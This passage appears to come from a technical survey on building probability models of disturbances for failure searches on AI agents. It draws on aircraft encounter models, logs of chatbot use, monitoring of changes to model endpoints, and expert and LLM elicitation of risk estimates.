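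A search could apply this test without knowing how often drivers cut in, and the search would discard the unavoidable crash with a car that swerves at the last moment. For a purchasing agent, the counterpart of the attentive driver might be a competent clerk with the same messages, tools and time. If such clerks would usually notice that an order for twelve cases should have been for twelve bottles, the agent's mistake was preventable. This comparison is less useful for failures that no clerk could cause, such as twenty agents making the same mistake within a second.

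#### IEEE 2846

The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers of automated vehicles have to use in their safety models. These assumptions include how hard the vehicle ahead may brake and how fast a neighbouring vehicle may move sideways. The standard specifies which quantities need a limit but leaves the values to developers and authorities.

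The choice of value affects how much traffic a road can carry. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and the rear car has a reaction time of 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the developer assumes that the car in front brakes equally hard, a gap of 30 metres is enough. If the car in front may brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 49 metres, so a full road carries fewer cars.

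Agent developers could adopt the same structure before anyone agrees on specific limits. They could list the quantities that every tester must limit, such as the number of agents that one update may change, the age of the data a tool may return and the number of times a user may revise a request. Two teams with different limits could then at least see where their tests differ.

### When worst cases flag everything

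The usual objection to all of these methods is that a wide enough set makes every failure look serious. Suppose a team uses a relative entropy set with a radius of 0.01 nats and investigates any failure whose probability exceeds 1 in 100,000 under at least one distribution in the set. A failure would escape investigation only if its reference probability were below about 1 in $10^{440}$. The team would therefore have to investigate every failure on its list, as it would in a search without likelihoods.

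Analysts of tolerated deviations face the same problem. Shih and colleagues observe that most of the deviations in such an analysis are physically impossible, like a machine delivering parts it never received. They had two language models list the deviations that could happen, then ran the exact calculation on only those lists. For the small factory example, the researchers judged 89 per cent of one model's list to be feasible and 54 per cent of the other's. On a communication protocol, the second model listed 60 feasible deviations, of which the first had found only 5. Filtering makes the results manageable, but a guarantee based on the first model's list would not cover the other 55.

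A better reply is to use the set to find conclusions that hold throughout it. This may produce a short and useful list, whereas asking which failures might be serious will produce a long one for any wide set. For example, the Therac-20 is at least as safe as the Therac-25 under every deviation in the model, and the bulk instruction outranks the forged record under every distribution that fits the counts. Widening the set can only remove such conclusions, so those that remain do not depend on a guess about the true distribution.

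One version of an agent may tolerate late replies but not duplicate ones, while another does the opposite. Neither is more robust than the other, and the developers cannot choose between them until they know which fault is more common.

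## Distributions learned from records of normal operation

The most direct way to learn which faults are common is to count them during normal operation. Aviation engineers have done this since the 1980s, and the developers of AST could use the resulting models of how aircraft encounter each other in flight. AI agents also leave plenty of records, but few of those records show how often each kind of disturbance occurs.

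### The aircraft encounter models

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when one becomes a threat. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires safety studies before such a system enters service. Flight tests cover only a few situations, so engineers also simulate millions of close encounters between two aircraft. They draw these encounters from a probability distribution called an encounter model.

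*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a model built for the FAA at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The team collected nine months of data from more than 120 radars across the United States, covering about 24 million flight hours. They first identified 5.2 million possible encounters, then used stricter tests to keep the pairs of aircraft that the collision-avoidance system TCAS might treat as a threat and that the radars had tracked well. They set aside pairs in which neither aircraft was likely to be in contact with air traffic control, because a separate model covers them. They also removed formation flights, landings on parallel runways and flights in special-use airspace.

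This left 411,867 encounters. Very few of these would have ended in a near collision even without TCAS. The model therefore learns from common situations and extrapolates to dangerous ones.

#### Variables and networks

Sixteen variables describe an encounter between two aircraft. Four give the altitude layer, the airspace class and the category of each aircraft. Eight give the speed, acceleration, turn rate and climb rate of each aircraft. The last four describe the aircraft's positions at closest approach, including the horizontal and vertical distances between them.

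A table with a probability for every combination of sixteen variables would need far more data than the radars could supply. The team used a Bayesian network instead, which draws an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly affect it, called its parents. The joint probability is then a product of much smaller tables:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_{16}) = \prod_{i=1}^{16} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

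For example, the class of airspace depends only on the altitude layer. A second network gives the probabilities of each aircraft's turn rate and climb rate one second later, given its current rates. This network provides what AST needs, a probability for each disturbance given the current state.

The team chose the arrows using a score that reflects how probable the radar data would be under each network. A network with too few arrows misses real dependencies, such as the rarity of fast turns during fast climbs. If it has too many, each probability must be estimated from very few encounters. In the companion model for aircraft that fly without air traffic control, a network without arrows needs 16 parameters, one with every possible arrow needs 7.65 million, and the best-scoring one needs 9,296 (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008, *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the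 National Airspace System*).

There are too many possible networks to score them all, so the team used a heuristic search. They limited each variable to five parents in the first network and fixed an order in which airspace could affect aircraft type but not the reverse. These choices required some judgement, but less than in earlier models, whose designers had largely chosen the dependencies themselves.

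More data also let the team drop the assumption that aircraft make at most one manoeuvre in each dimension. The first US model, from 1984, used 1,683 encounters and represented only vertical motion. Its European successors made that assumption, but the new radar tracks showed that aircraft often make several manoeuvres.

#### Drawing a new encounter

To generate an encounter, the program draws the altitude layer first, then the class of airspace given that layer, and then the remaining variables in the order set by the arrows. In the lowest layer, 22,504 of 197,960 encounters took place in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The model adds 1 to the count for each of the four classes, so the probability of Class B in that layer is 22,505 divided by 197,964, or about 0.114. For most variables, the program draws a range, such as 100 to 200 knots, and then picks an exact value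 at random within it. The second network moves the aircraft forward one second at a time.

Adding 1 to each count ensures that no transition has a probability of zero, but it also lets the model generate encounters that cannot happen. Between 18,000 and 29,000 feet, all 7,718 recorded encounters were outside Class B airspace, which does not reach that high. The model still gives Class B a probability of about 1 in 7,700 there. This hardly affects an estimate of average risk, but a search for failures could return one of these impossible combinations.

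### How pilots respond to warnings

A TCAS warning helps only if the pilots follow it. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) examined 80,955 recorded encounters in which the first warning was to climb or descend. It counted a response if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. Pilots responded in 56 per cent of the encounters.

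The rate fell to 29 per cent when the warning opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent, and to 7 per cent when this happened during a landing on parallel runways, where pilots can often see the other aircraft. In a Bayesian network, five properties predict the response: whether the warning opposes the aircraft's current climb or descent, whether the aircraft is landing on parallel runways, whether the warning is to climb or descend, the horizontal distance and the vertical speed.

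Londner and Moss then simulated nearly 4 million encounters drawn from the Lincoln Laboratory model. They compared response rates that varied by encounter with a constant rate of 66 per cent, the average of the varying rates. The remaining collision risk was higher with varying rates, by 21 per cent when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11 per cent when only one did.

A short calculation explains the gap. Take an encounter in which one aircraft has TCAS, and let $P_0$ be the probability of a near collision without it. Let $r$ be the probability that the pilot responds and $b$ the amount by which responding lowers the probability of a near collision. The remaining risk is $P_0 - rb$, and its average over encounters is

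$$\mathbb{E}[P_0] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[b] - \operatorname{Cov}(r,b).$$

A constant response rate leaves out the last term. In the simulations, pilots were less likely to respond in encounters where responding helped most, so the covariance was negative and the constant rate understated the risk.

The true gap may be smaller than 21 per cent. Some of the lowest response rates came from recorded encounters in which the pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the warning. The simulation applied those rates to much more dangerous head-on encounters, where real pilots might behave differently.

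Testers of agents could make the same mistake when they model human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of 10-euro payment errors but only 40 per cent of 1,000-euro errors, and the two kinds are equally common. A simulation that applied the average catch rate of 65 per cent to every payment would predict an average loss of 177 euros per error, but the actual average would be about 300 euros.

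### Conditions that agents do not share

Lincoln Laboratory had several advantages. All the aircraft flew in one national airspace under common rules, and an Air Force squadron already gathered the radar feeds in one place. The radars measured the same few quantities, such as range, direction and altitude, every 5 to 12 seconds. The FAA required safety studies and paid for the model.

Stable physics also helped. An aircraft cannot change course instantly, so the team could fill in its position between radar sweeps and discard any report that implied a speed above 800 knots. Nobody can reconstruct a missing message in a conversation this way. The team could also assume that an aircraft's next movement depends only on its present state, which let them extract 20 million one-second transitions from their 411,867 encounters. An agent's next message may depend on the whole conversation so far,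 and few conversations repeat exactly.

Even aircraft models become outdated and have gaps. Kochenderfer and colleagues' model replaced US models that were more than ten years old and predated the rise of regional jets. They warn that their own data contain few, if any, drones, which may turn and climb at different rates from other aircraft. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists separate models for ocean flights, air-ambulance helicopters, gliders and balloons, and hobby drones. For commercial drones, the developers generated flight paths from maps of the infrastructure that the drones inspect. A tester without usage logs could similarly derive likely requests from the tasks that a service offers.

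### What users ask

The largest public records of AI use are conversations with chatbots, which could inform the part of a disturbance model that covers user requests. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes several of them. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT models in return for permission to share the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could talk to one model or compare several. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had made public through links. *EduWild* (2026) covers chatbots that educators built, mostly for students and colleagues.

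| Dataset | Size | Main gap for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | about 3.2 million conversations in the public release, 2023 to 2025 | conversations that a toxicity filter removed |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations with 25 models, 2023 | requests made to newer models |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations, April 2023 to October 2025 | conversations that users kept private |
| EduWild | 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots | links between conversations by the same user |

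These datasets can show which topics users raise, how they phrase requests and how often they change their minds. They can also supply material for user simulators. But they mostly record people talking to a chatbot, and a person may write differently to an agent that can spend money.

Filtering removes some of the requests that a failure search most needs. The public release of WildChat-4.8M leaves out a third of the roughly 4.8 million conversations in the original dataset. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses an earlier release and excludes conversations labelled adversarial or explicit from its sample. This made sense for a study of ordinary failures, but a tester who took request frequencies from that sample would estimate that users almost never attack chatbots.

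The number of conversations can also mislead. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces large spikes late in the WildChat-4.8M period to automated use, with many prompts repeating the same template for tasks such as translation. A tester who counted every prompt equally would mistake this automated use for a sudden rise in people's interest in those tasks. After removing addresses that many people probably shared, the study has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. That is too few to show how a typical user's requests change over time.

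Records of one agent's behaviour often lack the settings that produced it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, 145 of which were suitable for analysis. Donors chose what to share, and the transcripts do not include each companion's configuration. A tester could still use them to guess how another agent might reply, but could not tell which configurations make a given reply likely.

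### What tools do

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take, so this catalogue helps a tester decide which tools to disturb in a search. To assign probabilities, the tester would also need to know how many calls each tool received and how many of them went wrong, including those that returned bad data without an error message.

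Step-by-step records of agents at work, called trajectories, could supply these counts. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) analyses trajectories from benchmarks and calls for more of them to be made public. Benchmark designers choose the tasks and tools, so the fault rates in these records may differ greatly from those customers experience.

### Silent changes in models

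The closest counterpart to the radar data comes from monitoring models from outside. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only unusually large jumps.

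The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 for the provider Fireworks and 0.4 for xAI, and they detected none at OpenAI. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. None of the providers they contacted would describe what had changed.

This method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, which 23 per cent of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only the text of the replies. They used prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token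 every time.

The later study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. It counted a change only if the endpoint was steady for at least four days before and after, so it could detect changes on only about 15 of the 23 days. That gives roughly 3.7 changes per endpoint per year, four times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies covered different endpoints, and the earlier one's strict threshold may have missed smaller changes. A tester should therefore treat the rate as uncertain by at least a factor of four.

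These rates cover changes of any kind, including new hardware and altered instructions, and most of those changes may be harmless to a given agent. To estimate the chance of a faulty update, a tester could rerun the agent's own tests after each detected change and count how often they fail.

The monitoring also found signs that changes at different endpoints may share a cause. Together AI's public changelog shows that the company replaced one of the monitored models with an entirely different one and redirected a DeepSeek model to a newer version. The same DeepSeek model changed at two other providers during the monitoring, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues suggest that a similar swap may have happened across providers. A disturbance model that treats endpoints as independent would give such a coincidence far too low a probability.

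The prompts in that study are specific to each endpoint and may need replacing after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints and accumulates evidence over time. A shared set should make it easier to check whether several endpoints changed in the same way.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose an event has probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent occasions. The chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

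$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The same rule applies to rates over time. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, so the upper limit is 3 divided by 6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. DeepSeek's own endpoint also had none, but in only about 0.1 years of tracking, so its upper limit is about 30 changes per year.

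Both limits assume independence. If OpenAI always changed all 19 endpoints together, watching them for about four months would be no more informative than watching one. The limit would then be about 8 changes a year instead of 0.43.

In 100 days, the company's twenty purchasing agents would misread about 20 orders, which is enough to place the misreading rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. Under the rule, the company would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a faulty update to show that the probability of one is below 1 in 10,000 a day. A hundred companies could collect that many days of records in ten months, but if they all use the same supplier, the same update reaches all of them and their records are not independent.

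The choice of prior also matters more when counts are small. Suppose a supplier has shipped 50 releases without a fault. Adding 1 to each count, as in the aircraft model, gives a fault probability of 1 in 52, or 1.9 per cent. If the tester distinguishes twelve kinds of fault and adds 1 for each, the total rises to 12 in 63, or 19 per cent, which is more than three times the 95 per cent upper limit of 6 per cent. The increase comes entirely from how the tester divided up the faults. In the aircraft model's two lowest altitude layers, which each have more than 170,000 encounters, the added counts make almost no difference.

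### What larger logs would not solve

#### Missing exposure

Lincoln Laboratory knew how many hours the aircraft had flown, so it could calculate the number of encounters per flight hour. Yan and colleagues could count only the conversations that users shared. If some kind of request never appears among those 142,808 conversations, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 48,000 on its frequency. That limit applies to all conversations only if users share them at random, and people probably share impressive or funny ones more often.

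#### Privacy

The companies that run agents have much better records but often cannot publish them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* also analyses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but outsiders cannot check that analysis because the data are not public. Removing identities reduces the risk to users but also removes information. The users of the EduWild chatbots had no accounts, so a reader cannot tell whether their 900 conversations came from 900 people or from 90, which would mean far fewer independent trials.

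Lincoln Laboratory published the probability tables for its aircraft models but not the full database of flight tracks, and anyone can draw new encounters from the tables. As a compromise, an agent developer could likewise publish the number of calls to each type of tool and the number of each kind of fault, without any customer's text. The rarest entries might still identify someone, so the developer would probably have to merge or withhold them, and a search for unusual failures would then lose some of its most useful data.

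#### New releases

If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and its model changes monthly, a full month without failures supports an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the current version's failure rate, no matter how many years the service has run. A tester can combine records from several versions only by assuming that the versions have similar failure rates.

User behaviour may also change. Most conversations in the earlier WildChat release were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and people who have learned what newer models can do may now ask for different things.

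#### Agents that respond to each other

Even the radar data had a mild form of this problem. Kochenderfer and colleagues wanted to model how aircraft move when no collision avoidance system intervenes, but some of the pilots they recorded may have been following TCAS warnings, and the data did not show which ones. They left these encounters in and expected little bias, partly because US pilots followed the warnings relatively rarely.

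Agents may respond to each other in almost every message, so a log collected from one mix of agents $M$ can be used to estimate $p_M(x \mid s)$, the probability of message $x$ in state $s$ for that mix. A new agent can change both the messages and the states in which they occur. For example, if an airline's agent has negotiated 10,000 fares with a booking agent that always accepts the second offer, the log contains no examples of what the airline's agent does after a second refusal.

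If the booking agent's developers release a version that always refuses twice, they have no data for the situation it will create every time. The $n$ in the 3/n rule is the number of times that situation has occurred, which is zero here, so the log sets no limit. The developers could first give the new version to a few customers and record the replies, but those records would stay valid only until the airline changed its own agent.

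## Distributions elicited from experts

When the logs contain no examples of a situation, a tester can ask people who know the systems how likely it is. An engineer who has maintained agents through several model changes will have some idea of how often a supplier releases a bad model. Elicitation means using a fixed procedure to turn such judgments into probabilities. Nuclear regulators have long used it for failures that are too rare to estimate from counts.

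### From a range to a distribution

Suppose an expert estimates that a shared update will make all twenty purchasing agents misread their orders at most once a year and at least once every twenty years. This gives a daily probability between 1.4 and 27 in 10,000. The total probability of three separate misreadings on one day is 9.6 in 10,000, which lies inside that range, so the expert's estimate doesn't establish which failure class is more probable.

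A distribution over the range would show which ranking the expert thinks more likely, but the tester has to choose its shape, as with the contract that only limited delays, and that choice can reverse the ranking. With the same two numbers from the expert, spreading the probability evenly over the daily rate gives the update a 68 per cent chance of outranking the misreadings, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the rate gives 35 per cent.

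Asking for a median removes most of this freedom. The even spread implies a median of once in 1.9 years and the logarithmic spread implies once in 4.5 years, and the expert can say which is closer. Analysts commonly ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert's limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles and the median is once in 4.5 years, a log-normal distribution fits all three. Under that distribution, the update has a 31 per cent chance of being the more probable failure. The distribution's median is 6.1 in 10,000 a day, but its mean is 9.3 in 10,000, so the two failures will look almost equally probable to a tester who uses the mean in a search.

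People tend to state ranges that are too narrow. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) tries to reduce this overconfidence with four questions: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies in between. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used these questions to estimate how AI helps attackers. They fitted beta distributions to the answers about probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum $a$, a maximum $b$, a most likely value $m$ and a mean of

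$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

### Combining several experts

The usual way to pool experts is to average their distributions, giving expert $i$ a weight $w_i$:

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x).$$

Suppose one expert is nearly sure that the faulty update comes once a year, and another is nearly sure that it comes once in twenty years. The pooled distribution puts half its probability near each rate, which shows the disagreement. If the tester averages the experts' percentiles instead, the distribution has a single narrow peak at a rate neither expert believes. Averaging the rates puts that peak at 1.4 in 1,000 a day, and averaging their logarithms puts it at 0.61 in 1,000. The update ranks above the misreadings at the first rate and below them at the second.

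Murray, Quarks and colleagues gave their experts equal weights and took all the values for each simulated case from one expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together. A tester who wants to rank two failures can do the same, and compare them expert by expert before pooling the answers.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Besides the target questions, experts answer calibration questions from their field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the two scores that determine the weights.

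The calibration score measures how well an expert's percentiles match the true answers. Over many questions, 5 per cent of the true values should fall below an accurate expert's 5th percentile, 45 per cent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 per cent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 per cent above. Let $p_j$ be these four expected shares and $s_j$ the shares observed over $N$ questions. The score is approximately

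$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ \ge\ 2N\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In words, it is the chance that an accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can win by answering "somewhere between zero and a billion". The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the weight.

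Ten questions are enough to favour a better calibrated expert over an overconfident one, but not to rule the overconfident one out. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, split evenly around the medians, has a calibration score of 0.55. An overconfident expert with two true values below the ranges and two above scores 0.10. With the same proportion of misses on twenty questions, the overconfident expert's score would fall to 0.006.

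*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* covers 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one of them, but the comparison was biased in their favour because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. True values for the target questions rarely become available, so researchers also set the weights on some calibration questions and test them on the rest. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined the accuracy of point predictions. The median of a performance-weighted pool was 58 per cent better than a simpler combination of the experts' medians, and the median of an equally weighted pool was 29 per cent better. On these figures, about half the gain came from pooling whole distributions, which needs no calibration questions.

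### Agreement through discussion

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, relies on discussion instead of scores. Experts give estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers until the answers converge. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

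Convergence can come from a shared argument as easily as from the truth, as a small AI study illustrates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked for the probability that a cybercrime group succeeds in creating malware with the help of a language model. They told the experts that the probability without a model was 25 per cent and named the hardest task the model could solve, taken from a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. They invited twenty people, of whom seven answered every question, and then excluded two who had misunderstood it. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, in which discussion serves to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. These are the final answers of the remaining five, in per cent:

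| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

The two groups talked separately and settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development is messier than isolated exercises. A tester who had consulted only Group B would have seen two experts agree on 38 per cent and might have mistaken their agreement for precision.

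The later ransomware study by Murray and colleagues was more demanding. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Over two rounds, each expert made about fifty estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Answers about probabilities varied less between experts than those about numbers of attackers, attempts or losses, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline with no AI, and another gave the same value for every level of capability.

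The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This measures consistency with the group, not accuracy. A disturbance model needs rates, such as faulty updates per year, which also have no natural upper limit, so a tester should expect the wider kind of disagreement.

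### How errors in elicited numbers combine

A failure often has many possible causes, and engineers may ask experts for the probability of each. A fault tree connects the causes to the failure through AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. Joshi, Ruggeri and Wilson, in *Prior Robustness for Bayesian implementation of the Fault Tree Analysis*, describe a common way to set priors on these probabilities. The expert gives a mean and a measure of spread for each one, and the analyst finds the beta distribution that matches them. If the mean and standard deviation are both 0.01, its parameters are 0.98 and 97.

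Small errors in these priors can become large ones at the top of the tree, especially where many causes feed an OR gate. Suppose an expert estimates twenty rare causes, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, and sets every mean 10 per cent too high. The error for each cause is a tenth of a standard deviation. The failure probability is roughly the sum of the twenty, so its error is twenty times as large, but its standard deviation grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, which makes the error about 0.45 standard deviations. The combined estimate looks more certain than any of its parts, but it is still 10 per cent too high.

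Joshi and colleagues therefore surround each prior with a band. If $F$ is the elicited cumulative distribution, the edges of the band are $1-(1-F)^r$ and $F^r$, where $r$ depends on how far off the expert thinks $F$ might be. For an error of up to 10 percentage points, their exact formula gives an $r$ of about 1.31. Their shortcut, $r \approx 1/(1-K)$ for an error of $K$, gives 1.11, which allows for an error of only about 4 points. With the exact value, the chance that the faulty update outranks the misreadings lies between 22 and 38 per cent, so the expert still leans towards the misreadings, but not strongly.

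### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so several researchers have asked language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz gave five instances of a model different professional personas, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had them predict how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. The true rates came from three published benchmarks. For each prediction, the panel saw the other results and filled in the missing one.

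With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, the predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents. The predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. But the panelists' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. A tester could use the best guesses but would have to widen the ranges.

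Most of the accuracy depended on identifying the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. The models evidently had a good deal of information about the relative strength of well-known systems. They would have much less about an airline's private booking agent, whose prompts and tools are unpublished.

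Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the human studies. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. On the ransomware questions, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. Different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five.

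One apparent disagreement came from the wording of a question about ransoms. Its briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of 550,000 dollars. Four of five panelists multiplied the two numbers, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimate was within 6 per cent of the human median. Questions about agents are just as easy to confuse. For example, "How often does an update change the agents' behaviour?" and "How often does an update make them misread orders?" can have very different answers.

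Models' estimates may also differ from people's in a consistent direction. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of their human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks systematically lower than human participants did. Neither comparison shows whether the models or the people were right, because nobody knows the true values.

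*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds a concern about circularity, because the estimator has the same kind of architecture as the systems being assessed. If a model misreads "twelve cases" as "twelve bottles", it may also fail to see why an agent built on it would make that mistake.

### Questions with known answers

Cooke's method depends on calibration questions, and few good ones exist for agent ecosystems. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, contrast AI with flooding, where analysts can check a model against flood records. The catastrophic AI events that concern them have not happened. The workshop participants also pointed out that few people know both AI and the affected field, so a tester may have only a handful of experts to weight.

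Experts' estimates are somewhat easier to check for ordinary agent failures. A company could hold back last month's logs and ask experts what share of tool calls timed out, or how many orders the agents misread. It could also ask how many of 189 monitored endpoints changed in four months, provided the experts had not read the answer. Twenty such questions would be enough to identify an expert who is badly overconfident about common events.

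The result may not carry over to rare events. Someone who knows the timeout rate well may have no idea how often a supplier ships an update that breaks twenty agents at once, or what another company's agent does after a second refusal. Good calibration questions would have to resemble those, but the tester lacks the data to answer them, which is also why the tester needs experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model by experiment. A tester could install a deliberately faulty update in a test environment and count how many agents misread their orders. That would check the experts' estimates of what happens after such an update, but not of how often one arrives.

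### Whether comparisons are enough

One reply is that a most-likely-failure search needs only a ranking, and experts may know which of two events is more likely even when they cannot estimate either probability. Jackson and colleagues regard agreement on order as a good sign even when the numbers differ. The malware answers fit this view. The five experts were up to 37 points apart on the hardest task, yet all of them ranked the easiest task lowest and the two hardest highest, and disagreed only about the order of the two in between. However, they saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that this had nudged their estimates upwards.

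Ranking single disturbances by probability is not enough to rank failure paths, because a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. In the refund example, a changed request (1 in 10) followed by a timeout (1 in 20) has a probability of 1 in 200, which makes it more likely than a forged record at 1 in 1,000. If the forged record had a probability of 1 in 100, it would be the more likely path, even though the order of the three disturbances would be the same.

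Experts could instead compare whole failures in pairs. Ten candidates make only 45 pairs, but a search covers thousands of paths, so experts can only rank a list that the search has already produced. The tester must also word the question carefully. In a system of 20 agents, "three agents misread their orders" is 1,140 times as probable if it means any three agents as it is if it means a particular three.

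Joshi and colleagues describe a compromise in which the expert estimates the probability of one event and then says how much more or less likely each of the others is. A company could anchor the scale with a rate from its own logs. Suppose the expert judges a faulty shared update to be twenty times rarer than a misreading by a given agent. If each agent misreads 1 order in 100, the update has a probability of 5 in 10,000 a day and ranks below the three misreadings, at 9.6 in 10,000. If the misreading rate is instead 0.6 in 100, which would still be consistent with 100 days of logs, the update falls to 3 in 10,000 and the misreadings to 2.2 in 10,000. The update then ranks first, although the expert's comparison has not changed. Comparisons determine the order only when the failures need the same number of things to go wrong, or when the tester has measured the anchor well.

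### Labels of danger in place of probabilities

Experts can also guide a search without judging likelihood. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a self-driving car on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. Their AST search controlled the eight nearest cars, each of which could change lanes left or right, speed up, brake or do nothing. There were $5^8$ (390,625) possible combinations of actions at every step, and Du and Driggs-Campbell had no probability model for them.

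They had people label simulated situations as dangerous or safe, then trained a neural network to predict the labels. At each step before a failure, the search received the reward

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the network's average prediction that the situation is dangerous, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its predictions, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $h(s)$ is a simpler measure based on the distance to the car ahead. When the network is unsure, the distance counts for more, though its weight can never exceed a quarter because the predictions lie between 0 and 1.

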